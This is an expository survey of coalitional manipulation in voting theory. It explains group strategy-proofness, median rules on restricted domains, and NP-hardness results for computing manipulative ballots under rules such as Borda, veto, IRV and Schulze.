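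*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) defines the margin of victory as the size of the smallest group of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, whatever their preferences. In the plurality election it is six, because six of A's supporters could elect B. The smallest coalition that could change the winner and would want to has 11 members. A manipulating coalition must change the winner, so it cannot be smaller than the margin of victory. Even the smallest manipulating coalition can be much larger than the margin, and some elections have no manipulating coalition. Under IRV, B wins the same election and no coalition can manipulate. Six of B's supporters could elect A by moving A to the top of their ballots, but they have no reason to because they rank A last.

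The margin of victory is the right measure of vulnerability to counting errors or tampering, which can affect any ballot, but it overstates the danger from strategic voters.

### Truthful outsiders

The definition keeps outsiders' ballots fixed and truthful, even if some outsiders would also like to manipulate. Reyhani (2013), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting Systems*, calls this "naive manipulation". Bachrach and colleagues defend the assumption by considering a voter who wants to start a coalition. This voter mainly needs to find partners who would gain from working together. Once they have agreed, other potential manipulators may not notice, or may decide not to react because the consequences are uncertain unless they too can coordinate.

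Part of the defence for assuming that outsiders vote truthfully is convenience. Modelling outsiders who form their own coalitions requires non-cooperative game theory, in which each party chooses its actions separately, and the authors say that such models of voting are hard to analyse except in a few settings. A coalition could instead assume the worst about everyone else, but that approach has difficulties too. The authors present truthful outsiders as a good approximation for studying how coalitions form.

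The approximation can fail when two coalitions act at once. In the plurality election, suppose that 11 of C's supporters vote for B while 26 of B's supporters vote for C. Either group would have succeeded if everyone else had voted truthfully. With both acting, A gets 45 votes, C gets 35 and B gets 20, so A wins and both groups get the candidate they like least. Secrecy protects a coalition from a hostile reaction, but it also makes this outcome more likely.

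Slinko (2008), in *Coalitional Manipulation Under Realistic Assumptions*, objects to the computational model's assumption that manipulators can coordinate perfectly, vote last and know how everyone else has voted. In social choice theory, he says, the basic assumption is that voters know each other's sincere preferences but not how the others intend to vote. He also lists work that the model leaves out. Opinion polls may show a voter that potential partners exist, but not who they are. Someone has to calculate which ranking each member should submit and tell each member privately. The members must then obey, and Slinko sees no obvious way to make them.

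How serious this is depends on the voting rule. In the plurality election, a public appeal to C's supporters to vote for B would be enough, and if all 20 respond instead of 11, B wins by more. Under veto with 26 candidates, each of the 24 voters who lie needs a different instruction, and a single mistake leaves some candidate without a last-place vote, which prevents Z from winning.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that the coalition knows all the other votes also depends on what the model is for. Conitzer and colleagues point out that complete information is a special case of every model in which the coalition is uncertain about the other votes. If the ballots are hard to compute even for a fully informed coalition, they are also hard to compute in the more general setting. The assumption is therefore useful for showing that manipulation is hard. It is a weakness when the model is used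 to predict how often coalitions will succeed, because a real coalition will miss opportunities that a fully informed one would take. Conitzer and Walsh call full knowledge of the other votes "at best a rough approximation of the truth".

The regret Durand warns of can arise even if no coalition could realistically have formed. C's supporters need only learn after the count that 11 of them could have elected B.

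## When protection against single voters also protects against groups

A voting rule is group strategy-proof if no profile allows a coalitional manipulation. Every such rule is strategy-proof, but a strategy-proof rule may not be group strategy-proof, because two voters can sometimes achieve together what neither could alone. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) point out in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that only dictatorships have either property when there are three or more possible winners and all rankings are allowed.

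The difference matters when some rankings cannot occur. A domain is the set of rankings that voters might hold, and a restricted domain excludes some rankings. On a restricted domain, a voter's true ranking and any false ballot both come from that set.

### The median rule

Suppose three councillors must decide what percentage of a budget to spend on parks, and their ideal figures, or peaks, are 20, 40 and 70. Their preferences are single-peaked if each councillor, comparing two figures on the same side of their peak, prefers the one nearer to it. A councillor may rank figures on opposite sides of the peak either way, so the councillor whose peak is 40 may prefer 30 to 45 or 45 to 30.

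With an odd number of voters, the median rule picks the middle peak, here 40. The average of the three peaks would be about 43, but the councillor at 70 could manipulate it by reporting 100, which would raise it to about 53. Under the median rule, reporting 100 changes nothing, and reporting a figure below 40 lowers the result, which this councillor doesn't want.

The councillors at 20 and 70 hold two of the three votes, so any figure they both report will win. But the councillor at 20 prefers 40 to anything higher, and the councillor at 70 prefers 40 to anything lower, so they cannot agree on a change. The councillor at 40 already has their preferred figure and would not join any coalition.

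The same argument works for any odd number n of voters. Let x be the median of the true peaks, and suppose a coalition's false ballots raise the result to y. At least (n+1)/2 true peaks are at x or below, so at most (n−1)/2 are above x. For y to be the new median, at least (n+1)/2 reported peaks must be at y or above. So some voter whose true peak is at or below x has reported a peak at or above y. Outsiders vote truthfully, so this voter belongs to the coalition. But y is further above the voter's true peak than x is, so the voter is worse off. By the same reasoning, a coalition that lowers the median also makes one of its members worse off.

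The median is also the Condorcet winner. Everyone whose peak is at or below the median prefers it to any higher figure, and they form a majority. Likewise, a majority prefers it to any lower figure. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) describes a larger family of rules, due to Hervé Moulin (1980), that add n−1 fixed ballots to the voters' n peaks and elect the median of them all. With fixed ballots at 30 and 35, the councillors' result would be 35. Moulin proved that, on the single-peaked domain, these are the only strategy-proof rules that treat all voters alike and never elect a candidate when everyone would prefer another. They are also group strategy-proof, because the proof above still works if we count the fixed ballots as outsiders.

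The proof assumes that a voter who would end up worse off stays out of the coalition. If the councillor at 70 could pay the councillor at 40 to report 60, the result would be 60. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, exclude such payments and treat a coalition only as a way of coordinating reports.

### Choosing two numbers at once

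The median rule can fail to protect against groups when voters choose two numbers together. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) studies the choice of an interval, such as the start and end of a meeting. Each voter reports an ideal interval, and the median rule takes the median start and the median end. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning that a voter prefers one interval to another whenever its start lies between the other's start and the ideal start, and its end lies between the other's end and the ideal end.

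Suppose voter 1 wants a meeting from 9:00 to 15:00, voter 2 from 11:00 to 17:00 and voter 3 from 12:00 to 14:00. Voter 1 cares twice as much about the start time as the end time, voter 2 the reverse, and voter 3 cares equally about both. Each hour of error adds one point to a voter's dissatisfaction, or two points if the error is in the time that voter cares more about. If all three report truthfully, the meeting runs from 11:00 to 15:00.

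| Who reports 9:00–17:00 | Result | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11:00–15:00 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Voters 1 and 2 | 9:00–17:00 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Only voter 1 | 11:00–17:00 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Only voter 2 | 9:00–15:00 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If voters 1 and 2 both report 9:00 to 17:00, each concedes the time they care less about and gets the one they care more about. Both gain at voter 3's expense. Neither could have gained by misreporting alone, because the rule is strategy-proof.

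Many rules that use only the voters' ideal intervals are strategy-proof, but Yu proves that only two kinds of them are group strategy-proof. One kind fixes the start or the end of the interval in advance, so the voters choose a single number. The other depends on only one voter's report, within a fixed range. Yu first shows that with two voters, every other strategy-proof rule has a case in which both gain by reporting the same false interval, then extends the result to larger electorates.

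Yu also considers efficiency, which means that no other interval would make some voter better off and none worse off. With an odd number of voters, the ordinary median rule is the only one that is strategy-proof and efficient and treats all voters alike. With an even number, no rule has all three properties. Efficiency prevents the whole electorate from gaining together, but a coalition that excludes someone, such as voter 3, may still gain. With two or more voters, no rule that treats all voters alike is both efficient and group strategy-proof.

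How much this failure matters in practice depends on whether the coalition can enforce its agreement, which is harder under a secret ballot. In the table, voter 1's false report alone gives voter 2 the ideal meeting, so voter 2 would do better to break the agreement and vote truthfully. The same is true of voter 1. Coalition members face this temptation under every strategy-proof rule, because a false ballot never serves a voter better than the truthful one. Le Breton and Zaporozhets therefore recommend caution when a rule fails the group test, since the definition counts coalitions whose members would want to betray one another.

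### Which domains protect against groups

Le Breton and Zaporozhets showed that every strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof if the domain is what they call rich. In the simplest case, every candidate is first in some admissible ranking. The domain is then rich if, whenever an admissible ranking puts B above A, some admissible ranking puts B first and keeps below A everything that was below A.

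To see why this is enough, suppose a strategy-proof rule elects A on truthful ballots and a coalition's false ballots elect B, whom every member prefers. Richness lets us give each member a new ranking that puts B first and lifts nobody from below A to above A. We can then work out the winner in two ways:

- Starting from the truthful ballots, A must still win, because strategy-proof rules are monotonic. The argument for monotonicity in the case of unrestricted rankings also works here, since it compares only one voter's admissible ballots at a time.
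- Starting from the false ballots, let the members switch to the new rankings one by one. B must keep winning, because a voter who truly ranked B first would otherwise gain by going back to the old ballot.

A and B cannot both win, so the manipulation was impossible.

The single-peaked domain is rich because voters can rank two candidates on opposite sides of their peak either way, but the meeting domain is not rich. Voter 1 prefers 9:00–17:00 to 11:00–15:00, and 11:00–15:00 to 11:00–17:00. No admissible ranking puts 9:00–17:00 first and keeps 11:00–17:00 below 11:00–15:00, because the last two have the same start and a voter whose ideal is 9:00–17:00 prefers the 17:00 end.

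Richness is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that voters on a line always prefer the closer candidate. A voter at 50 then ranks 55 above 40 and 40 above 65, but a voter at 55 ranks 65 above 40, so the domain is not rich. The median rule is still group strategy-proof on this domain, because the proof requires only that preferences be single-peaked.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno gave a different condition, sequential inclusion, in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010). For any profile and any two candidates A and B, it applies to the voters who prefer B to A. Among them, voter i can go before voter j if j ranks B above every candidate that i ranks no higher than A. For any two of these voters, at least one must be able to go before the other, and the resulting order must contain no cycles. Some voter can then go before all the others.

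Now suppose a coalition wants to replace A with B, and its members cast their false ballots one at a time, starting with a member who can go before the rest. Under strategy-proofness, this first switch can only elect a winner whom that member ranks no higher than A. All the remaining members rank the new winner below B, so we can repeat the step with the new winner in A's place. The last member to switch therefore still prefers B to the current winner. If that final switch elected B, a single voter would have gained by misreporting, which strategy-proofness forbids.

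In the meeting example, neither voter can go first, because each ranks the other's ideal below the truthful result. Voter 1's ideal is 9:00–15:00 and voter 2's is 11:00–17:00.

Even if the two properties are equivalent on a domain, the domain may have no good rules. Le Breton and Zaporozhets consider how to divide a fixed budget among public goods. With two goods, the decision is a single number, and the median rule can be used. With three or more, the domain they study is still rich, but any strategy-proof rule that can produce every division is a dictatorship.

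### Few outcomes and indifferent voters

If a rule has at most three possible outcomes, strategy-proofness implies group strategy-proofness. Barberà and his co-authors proved this, and *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness* (2021) proves it another way. Sequential inclusion gives a short explanation. Suppose a coalition wants to move from A to B, and C is the only other outcome. A member who ranks C above A can go first, because that member prefers both other outcomes to A. If no member ranks C above A, all of them rank C below B, and anyone can go first. The meeting example still works if the only options are to start at 9:00 or 11:00 and end at 15:00 or 17:00, so a rule with four outcomes can be strategy-proof without being group strategy-proof.

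Majority rule between two candidates is therefore group strategy-proof if a manipulation must benefit every member of the coalition. Suppose one voter prefers A, two prefer B and two are indifferent and abstain, so B wins. If the two indifferent voters support A instead, A wins by three to two. The supporter of A gains and the indifferent voters lose nothing. This counts as a manipulation only under the weaker condition that someone in the coalition gains and nobody in it loses. *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (2020) is about rules of this kind.

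### Locating something nobody wants nearby

Voters choosing a site for a landfill or a prison may have single-dipped preferences, meaning that each has a least preferred point on the line and likes locations on either side more the further they are from it. Each voter's favourite location is therefore one end of the line. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, recall earlier results that any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must choose one of the two ends and is also group strategy-proof.

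Their own work allows a rule to choose several locations, provided that each is some voter's favourite. The possible outcomes are then the left end, both ends and the right end. A rule that treats all voters alike has two thresholds. With nine voters and thresholds of four and seven, for example, the rule chooses the left end if at most three people vote for the right end, both ends if four to six do, and the right end if seven or more do.

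These rules also resist manipulation by groups. Each voter wants the outcome to be as far left or as far right as possible. If a coalition gains by moving it to the right, all its members prefer the right, so the only false report they can make is a vote for the left. Under a strategy-proof rule, that never moves the outcome to the right. Here the outcomes form a single line and each voter wants to move along it in one of two directions, whereas with a meeting, two voters can trade a change in the start time for a change in the end time. The problem with intervals therefore comes from these trades, not from choosing more than one point.

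A facility such as a nightclub may attract some residents and repel others. In *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2023) assume that the planner knows whether each person's preferences are single-peaked or single-dipped. They show that every strategy-proof rule then works in two steps. People with single-peaked preferences first report their peaks, which narrows the choice to at most two locations. People with single-dipped preferences then report their least preferred points, which settles any remaining choice. All these rules are also group strategy-proof.

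### When preferences do not fit the domain

All these guarantees depend on the voters' real preferences, which the designer of a rule cannot observe. Suppose 101 voters choose a spending level by the median rule, with 40 peaks at 20, 21 at 40 and 40 at 70. The median is 40. The 40 voters who want 70 think the project should be done properly or kept small, so they rank 70 first, 20 second and 40 last. None of them can change the result alone, but if 11 of them report 20, it wins with 51 of the 101 ballots, and all 11 prefer it to 40. Allowing only single-peaked ballots would not prevent this, because the rule uses only the reported peaks, and 20 is a valid peak.

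Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, consider candidates arranged on a tree, a branching network whose simplest case is a line. They show that a family of rules called extreme rules is strategy-proof only on the single-peaked domain for that tree.

One reply is that a designer who gives up single-peakedness has little to replace it with. *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness* shows that if a sufficiently varied domain has a strategy-proof rule that uses only voters' favourites, treats voters alike and elects any unanimous favourite, then preferences on that domain must satisfy a generalised form of single-peakedness. This makes the assumption hard to avoid, but gives no reason to think that it holds for a particular electorate. It is more plausible when the options have a natural order, as locations along a road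 do, and less plausible when voters may prefer either extreme to a compromise.

Another reply is that a rule may be hard to exploit even when the assumption fails. If 11 of the voters expected to want 40 actually wanted 70, there would be 51 peaks at 70, and truthful voting would elect 70. This is the favourite of the 11 manipulators, but their false ballots would elect 20 instead. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) asks how much voters must know about the others to avoid such risks. One case it covers is voting by quotas, which selects each object that enough voters include in their favourite set. Truthful voting is always best there under a restriction called separability, and the paper examines what happens without it. Arribillaga and colleagues find that some median rules still protect against smaller coalitions that know nothing about the outsiders' votes.

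## Computing the coalition's ballots when votes have weights

If voters may rank the candidates in any order, every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates can be manipulated. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed that a rule might still be safe in practice if working out which false ballot to cast took too much computing time. The paper assumed that the manipulator already knows everyone else's vote, so the calculation is the only obstacle.

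The difficulty of finding a manipulative ballot is a useful protection only if counting the votes remains easy. Bartholdi and colleagues gave the example of a version of Copeland's rule that breaks a tie by adding up the Copeland scores of the candidates each tied candidate has beaten, much as chess federations do. Finding the winner under this rule is quick. But a voter who helps a favourite win more comparisons also raises the tie-break score of every rival who has beaten that favourite, and Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a ballot that elects a given candidate is NP-hard. For plurality, Borda, maximin and ordinary Copeland, they found a fast method that a single voter can use to find such a ballot.

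Conitzer and colleagues thought the question especially important when the voters are software agents, because once someone writes a program for strategic voting, any number of agents can run it. Conitzer and Walsh add that manipulation gives well-informed voters more influence than others and wastes effort even if everyone is equally good at it. Making manipulation hard to compute only partly addresses these complaints. If one bloc has enough computing power to manipulate and the others don't, the difficulty makes their influence less equal.

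### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input multiplies the work of an n³-step algorithm by eight, whereas adding a single item doubles the work of a 2ⁿ-step algorithm. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm.

NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. Deciding whether a coalition can elect its target candidate is in NP under any rule whose winner can be computed in polynomial time, because the coalition's ballots are the evidence. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time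 algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and none exists if P differs from NP.

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to rewrite every case of a known NP-hard problem as a case of the new one. Such a proof means only that some cases are hard, which is the main objection to relying on NP-hardness to prevent manipulation.

### Equal votes and few candidates

When votes are equal and there are few candidates, a coalition can check every joint vote it could cast. With m candidates, each of the coalition's n members has m! possible rankings. Since the votes are equal, the result depends only on how many members cast each ranking. Each of these m! numbers lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n+1)^(m!) different joint votes. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, this is a polynomial in n when m is fixed. The coalition can compute the result for each joint vote and see whether its target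 ever wins.

In the 100-voter election, each of the 20 supporters of C can submit one of six rankings. If only the number of supporters submitting each ranking matters, there are 53,130 possible joint votes, because the six headcounts must add up to 20. The upper bound of 21⁶, or about 86 million, ignores that constraint. If it also mattered who cast which ballot, there would be 6²⁰ possibilities, or nearly 3.7 quadrillion.

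The exponent m! is 24 with four candidates and 120 with five, so trying every joint vote soon becomes impractical. A coalition of 20 members choosing among four candidates has about 960 billion different joint votes. The bound therefore gives no practical method for most elections, but it shows that the problem is not NP-hard when votes have equal weight and the number of candidates is fixed, unless P equals NP.

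Earlier hardness proofs, including the one for the modified Copeland rule, let the number of candidates grow without limit. Conitzer and colleagues wanted results for elections with three or four candidates, so they turned to weighted votes.

### Dividing the vetoes exactly in half

A vote of weight k counts as k identical ballots. Shareholders have weighted votes if they vote in proportion to their shares, as do parties in a parliament if each votes as a bloc. Coalition members with different weights are not interchangeable. If 60 members all have different weights, and each has only two ballots worth considering, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion billion. If the members have only two or three distinct weights, they can count ballots separately for each weight, and the number of joint votes is again polynomial.

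In *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm used the veto rule to show that weights can make manipulation computationally hard. Their proof starts from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Let the numbers be k₁, k₂ and so on, with a total of 2K, so each group must total K.

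They turn any such list into an election with a target candidate T and two rivals, A and B:

- Outsiders with a combined weight of 2K−1 rank T last.
- For each number kᵢ on the list, the coalition has one member of weight 2kᵢ, so its total weight is 4K.

The candidate with the least last-place weight wins. No member gains by ranking T last, so T's last-place weight is 2K−1. For T to win, A and B must each receive at least 2K. The coalition's total weight is 4K, so it must give exactly 2K to each, which is possible only if the original numbers split into two groups with equal sums.

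| | List 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | List 3, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 4 |
| Members' weights | 6, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 4 |
| Outsiders' weight against T | 9 | 7 |
| Most even split between A and B | 10 and 10 | 10 and 6 |
| Winner | T | The rival with 6 |

In the first election, the members with weights 6 and 4 rank A last and the other four rank B last. T wins with 9 last-place votes, against 10 for each rival. In the second, the coalition has more than enough weight to elect T but can't divide it evenly between the two rivals. Sixteen members with one vote each would succeed easily, with eight ranking A last and eight ranking B last.

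Because the weights are doubled, the coalition can produce only even totals, while the outsiders' total is odd. T therefore never ties with a rival, so the result is the same whether or not a tie counts as a win.

A fast method for choosing the coalition's ballots under veto would thus also solve PARTITION. Conversely, a coalition can use methods for PARTITION to choose its ballots, and there are good ones when the numbers are not too large. One is to list every total that some group of the numbers can reach. From 3, 3 and 2 one can make 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, but not 4. To include another number, one adds it to each total already on the list. The list never has more entries than the sum of the numbers plus one, so a computer can handle weights in the millions. The list becomes unmanageable only if the weights run to dozens of digits. The weights of parliamentary blocs and most shareholdings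 are far smaller than that, so this proof gives votes among them little protection against manipulation.

### How many candidates each rule needs

Conitzer and colleagues found the exact number of candidates at which the weighted problem becomes NP-complete for nine rules. Seven are the rules introduced at the start. The other two are versions of the cup, a knockout tournament in which a majority vote decides each match between two candidates. Voters know the schedule of the ordinary cup before they vote, while the schedule of the randomized cup is drawn afterwards.

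| Rule | Electing a target is hard from | Stopping a candidate is hard from |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 candidates | never |
| Veto | 3 candidates | never |
| IRV | 3 candidates | 3 candidates |
| Plurality with runoff | 3 candidates | 3 candidates |
| Copeland | 4 candidates | never |
| Maximin | 4 candidates | never |
| Randomized cup | 7 candidates | left open |
| Cup | never | never |
| Plurality | never | never |

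With only two candidates, all the rules amount to a majority vote, so the coalition's ballots are easy to compute. Conitzer and colleagues consider a rule more resistant to manipulation if this computation becomes hard with fewer candidates.

In all the easy cases for electing a target, any coalition that can succeed can do so by casting identical ballots. It then needs to test at most m! ballots, and its members' individual weights don't matter. In the hard cases, some coalitions can succeed only by dividing their weight between different ballots.

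Maximin with three candidates is easy because the coalition's members can all cast the same ballot. If some set of ballots elects T over A and B, every member can put T first, since that never hurts T. At least one rival, say A, must then get no more votes against T than against the other rival. Otherwise A and B would each do worse against the other than against T, so whichever of them had at least half the votes against the other would have even more against T, and T could not win. All the members can therefore vote T>A>B. Ranking A above B leaves T's score unchanged, along with A's, which is its number of votes against T. It can only lower B's score, so T still wins.

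Under Borda, a member who puts T first must still give a point to one rival for second place. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* constructs elections in which the coalition has to split these points equally between the two rivals. For example, it turns the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 into an election with 58 outsiders, 29 voting A>B>T and 29 voting B>A>T, and six members with a combined weight of 60. A and B start with 87 points each. If all the members put T first, T gets 120, so T wins only if neither rival gets more than 32 of the 60 points for second place. Since every member's weight is a multiple of six, each rival must get exactly 30. The coalition faces the same difficulty under every scoring rule that gives second place an advantage over last. Plurality is the only exception, because the members can put T first without giving a point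 to anyone else.

Under IRV, the coalition may have to support one rival to eliminate a more dangerous one. For the same list, Conitzer and Sandholm's election has 29 outsiders who vote B>T>A, 20 who vote A>B>T and 20 who vote T>A>B, and the coalition has a total weight of 20. If all its members put T first, T has 40 votes, B 29 and A 20. A is eliminated, A's ballots go to B, and B beats T by 49 to 40. But if half the coalition's weight goes to A and half to T, they have 30 votes each, and B is eliminated with 29. B's ballots go to T, who beats A by 59 to 30. The split must be exactly equal, because otherwise either A or T has fewer votes than B and is eliminated first. With three candidates, the proof also covers plurality with runoff.

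The proof for Copeland needs a fourth candidate to create a similar conflict. The outsiders' votes settle every comparison except the one between A and B, and T wins outright only if A and B tie. Only this proof depends on counting a tie for first place as a failure.

In the randomized cup, the coalition tries to raise T's probability of winning above a given level. With up to six candidates, identical ballots are enough. With seven, Conitzer and colleagues constructed an election in which T is most likely to win if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No single ranking supports all three results, so the coalition must put half its weight on ballots that begin A>B>C and half on ballots that begin C>A>B.

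### Why plurality and the cup stay easy

Under plurality, the coalition needs to check only one set of ballots, in which every member votes for T. If T doesn't win with those, no other ballots can make T win.

For the cup, the coalition works up the tournament, finding every candidate who could win each match. A candidate can win a match if the coalition can bring that candidate to it and can also bring an opponent whom that candidate can beat. The coalition can do both at once because each match depends only on how voters rank the two candidates in it. Members can therefore choose one order for the candidates in T's half of the draw and another for those in the other half, then rank everyone in T's half above everyone in the other. The computation takes time polynomial in the number of candidates, and the members' weights matter only through their total.

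In the 100-voter election, suppose A plays B and the winner meets C. On truthful ballots, B, the Condorcet winner, wins both matches. C's 20 supporters can't make C beat B, but C can beat A, so they want A to win the first match. All 20 vote C>A>B instead of their truthful C>B>A, which gives A a 65 to 35 victory over B. C, their favourite, then beats A by 55 to 45. If A plays C first and the winner meets B, the coalition can't elect C, because C would have to beat B in the final. If the schedule is random, the coalition must choose its ballots before it knows the order of the matches.

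### Stopping a candidate

For Borda, veto, Copeland and maximin, it is always easy to find out whether a coalition can stop a given candidate D from winning. Conitzer and Sandholm's method runs one test for each of the other m−1 candidates, in which every coalition member ranks that candidate first, D last and the rest in any order. If D wins every test, the coalition cannot stop D from winning.

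The method requires each candidate to have a score that never falls when voters move that candidate up. If some set of ballots makes A finish ahead of D, then moving A to the top and D to the bottom of every member's ballot keeps A ahead, because it can't lower A's score or raise D's. In the earlier veto example, a coalition with weights 6, 6 and 4 couldn't elect T, but it can stop A by ranking A last on every ballot. It doesn't need to find an exact split because it doesn't care which other candidate wins.

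IRV has no such scores, because whether a candidate wins depends on who is eliminated first. To show that stopping a candidate can be hard, Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm built an election in which D wins the last round against either rival. The coalition must therefore keep both A and B ahead of D in the first round. For the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, voters outside the coalition give A and B 30 first places each and D 39. The coalition, with a total weight of 20, can eliminate D only by giving exactly 10 to each rival.

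Researchers still apply these methods to new rules. In *Skating System Unveiled*, Horn, Nüsken and colleagues (2025) studied the rule that decides each dance in the final of a ballroom tournament. Judges rank the couples, and the rule looks for a couple whom a majority of judges place first, then in the top two, and so on, with further steps to break ties. Horn and colleagues proved that the weighted problem is NP-complete for a coalition that wants to elect a target, but solvable in polynomial time for one that wants to stop a candidate. The result has little bearing on actual finals, which rarely have more than six couples and give every judge's vote equal weight. Three colluding judges who rank six couples have about 62 million different joint votes, few enough for a computer to try them all.

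### Ranked pairs and Schulze

Two more rules that elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists became prominent after these results. Ranked pairs goes through the head-to-head contests from the largest margin to the smallest and builds a ranking of the candidates, skipping any pair whose order the earlier contests already determine. The candidate at the top of the finished ranking wins.

Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, proved that electing a target under ranked pairs with weighted votes is easy with up to four candidates, where identical ballots are again enough, and NP-complete with five or more. In the five-candidate proof, the target, T, loses narrowly to two rivals, B1 and B2, and can finish above them only through a chain of larger victories from T to A1 or A2 and then to B1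 or B2. If either B1 or B2 beats the other, that result enters the ranking too early and breaks the chain. The coalition must therefore make them tie, which requires exactly half its weight to rank B1 above B2.

The Schulze rule also uses margins, but it compares chains of victories. The strength of a chain from A to B is the smallest margin along it. A candidate wins if, for every rival, the strongest chain from the candidate to the rival is at least as strong as the strongest chain back. Organisations including Wikimedia and Debian use this rule.

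Weights give almost no protection against manipulation under Schulze's rule. Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues proved in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) that if a coalition can make a candidate a winner, possibly tied with others, it can also do so with every member casting the same ballot. In their example, four members have weights 10, 3, 2 and 5. The first three vote C>E>D>B>A and the fourth votes C>A>E>D>B, which puts C among the tied winners. If all four vote C>E>D>A>B, C is still among them. The shared ballot follows the order of the strongest chains that start from C, so none of those chains becomes weaker. It also ranks the other candidates by the strength of their chains back to C, so that no candidate's chain to C becomes stronger than C's chain to that candidate.

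Testing every possible shared ballot is feasible with a handful of candidates, but 15 candidates can be ranked in more than a trillion ways. Müller and Kosub (2018), in *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting*, found a polynomial-time method for any number of candidates. For each rival, it computes an upper limit on the strength of the chains from that rival back to T in any successful manipulation. The coalition can make T the sole winner exactly when each rival's limit is greater than that rival's margin over T after all members rank T first. The method also constructs a single ballot for every member to cast. Only the coalition's total weight matters, so members with weights 6, 6 and 4 can do whatever 16 voters of weight 1 can. Müller and Kosub add that an earlier algorithm for preventing a candidate from winning under Schulze also works for weighted votes.

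Hemaspaandra and colleagues report that Parkes and Xia saw good reason to adopt ranked pairs in practice because it resisted more kinds of attack than Schulze. Hemaspaandra's group weakened this argument by finding a method for ranked pairs that is fast whenever there are few candidates and the coalition's members have few distinct weights. The weighted result therefore gives ranked pairs no advantage over Schulze when all the coalition's members have the same weight, however many members there are.

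## Computing the coalition's ballots when votes are equal

Weighted votes can make manipulation hard with only three or four candidates, but when votes are equal, NP-hardness can be proved only if the number of candidates is unbounded.

The table shows which rules are hard to manipulate when votes are equal. "Easy" means a polynomial-time method works for any number of candidates. Two of the rules are elimination versions of Borda. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score, and Baldwin's repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest. Both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

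| Rule | Electing a target with one voter | With a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, plurality with runoff | easy | easy |
| Schulze | easy | easy |
| Borda | easy | NP-hard, even for two members |
| Maximin | easy | NP-hard |
| Copeland | easy | NP-hard, except perhaps when a tie counts as half a win |
| IRV, ranked pairs, Nanson, Baldwin | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Piotr Faliszewski, Edith Hemaspaandra and Henning Schnoor proved in 2008 and 2010 that computing the coalition's ballots under Copeland is NP-hard even when the coalition has only two members. Their proofs cover every value for a tie except the usual one, half a win.

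Under veto, the candidate with the fewest last places wins, so the coalition only has to count how many more last places each rival needs. Suppose T, the target candidate, has ten last places and three rivals have eight, nine and twelve. Three members must rank the first rival last and two must rank the second rival last, so a coalition of five is enough. For plurality with runoff, *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem* (Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2009) gives an algorithm that tries each rival in turn as T's opponent in the runoff. The coalition gives that rival just enough first places to qualify, gives the rest to T, and checks whether T wins.

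### Why two Borda ballots are hard to find

A single voter who wants to elect T under Borda should rank T first and the rivals from weakest to strongest. The complexity of computing the ballots for two voters remained open until 2011, when Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger and a second group independently proved the problem NP-hard. In 2014 Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues set out the second group's proof in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules*.

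The problem is to decide, given a list of q whole numbers that add up to q(q+1), whether two orderings of the numbers 1 to q can be added position by position to give the list. For 3, 4, 5 they can, because adding 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 gives that list. For 2, 2, 8, 8 they can't, because each 2 must be 1+1 and each ordering contains only one 1. This problem is NP-complete.

The list can be turned into an election. Suppose both coalition members put T first, which fixes T's final score. Each rival then has a gap, the number of points it can still receive without overtaking T. The outsiders' ballots give q rivals gaps equal to the numbers on the list. One more rival has a gap of zero, so both members must rank it last, and another is so weak that it can safely take second place on both ballots. That leaves each member the scores 1 to q to give to the q rivals. The two members' scores add up to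 the sum of the gaps, so the members must fill every gap exactly, which means finding the two orderings. For the list 3, 4, 5, one member gives the three rivals 1, 3 and 2 points and the other gives them 2, 1 and 3.

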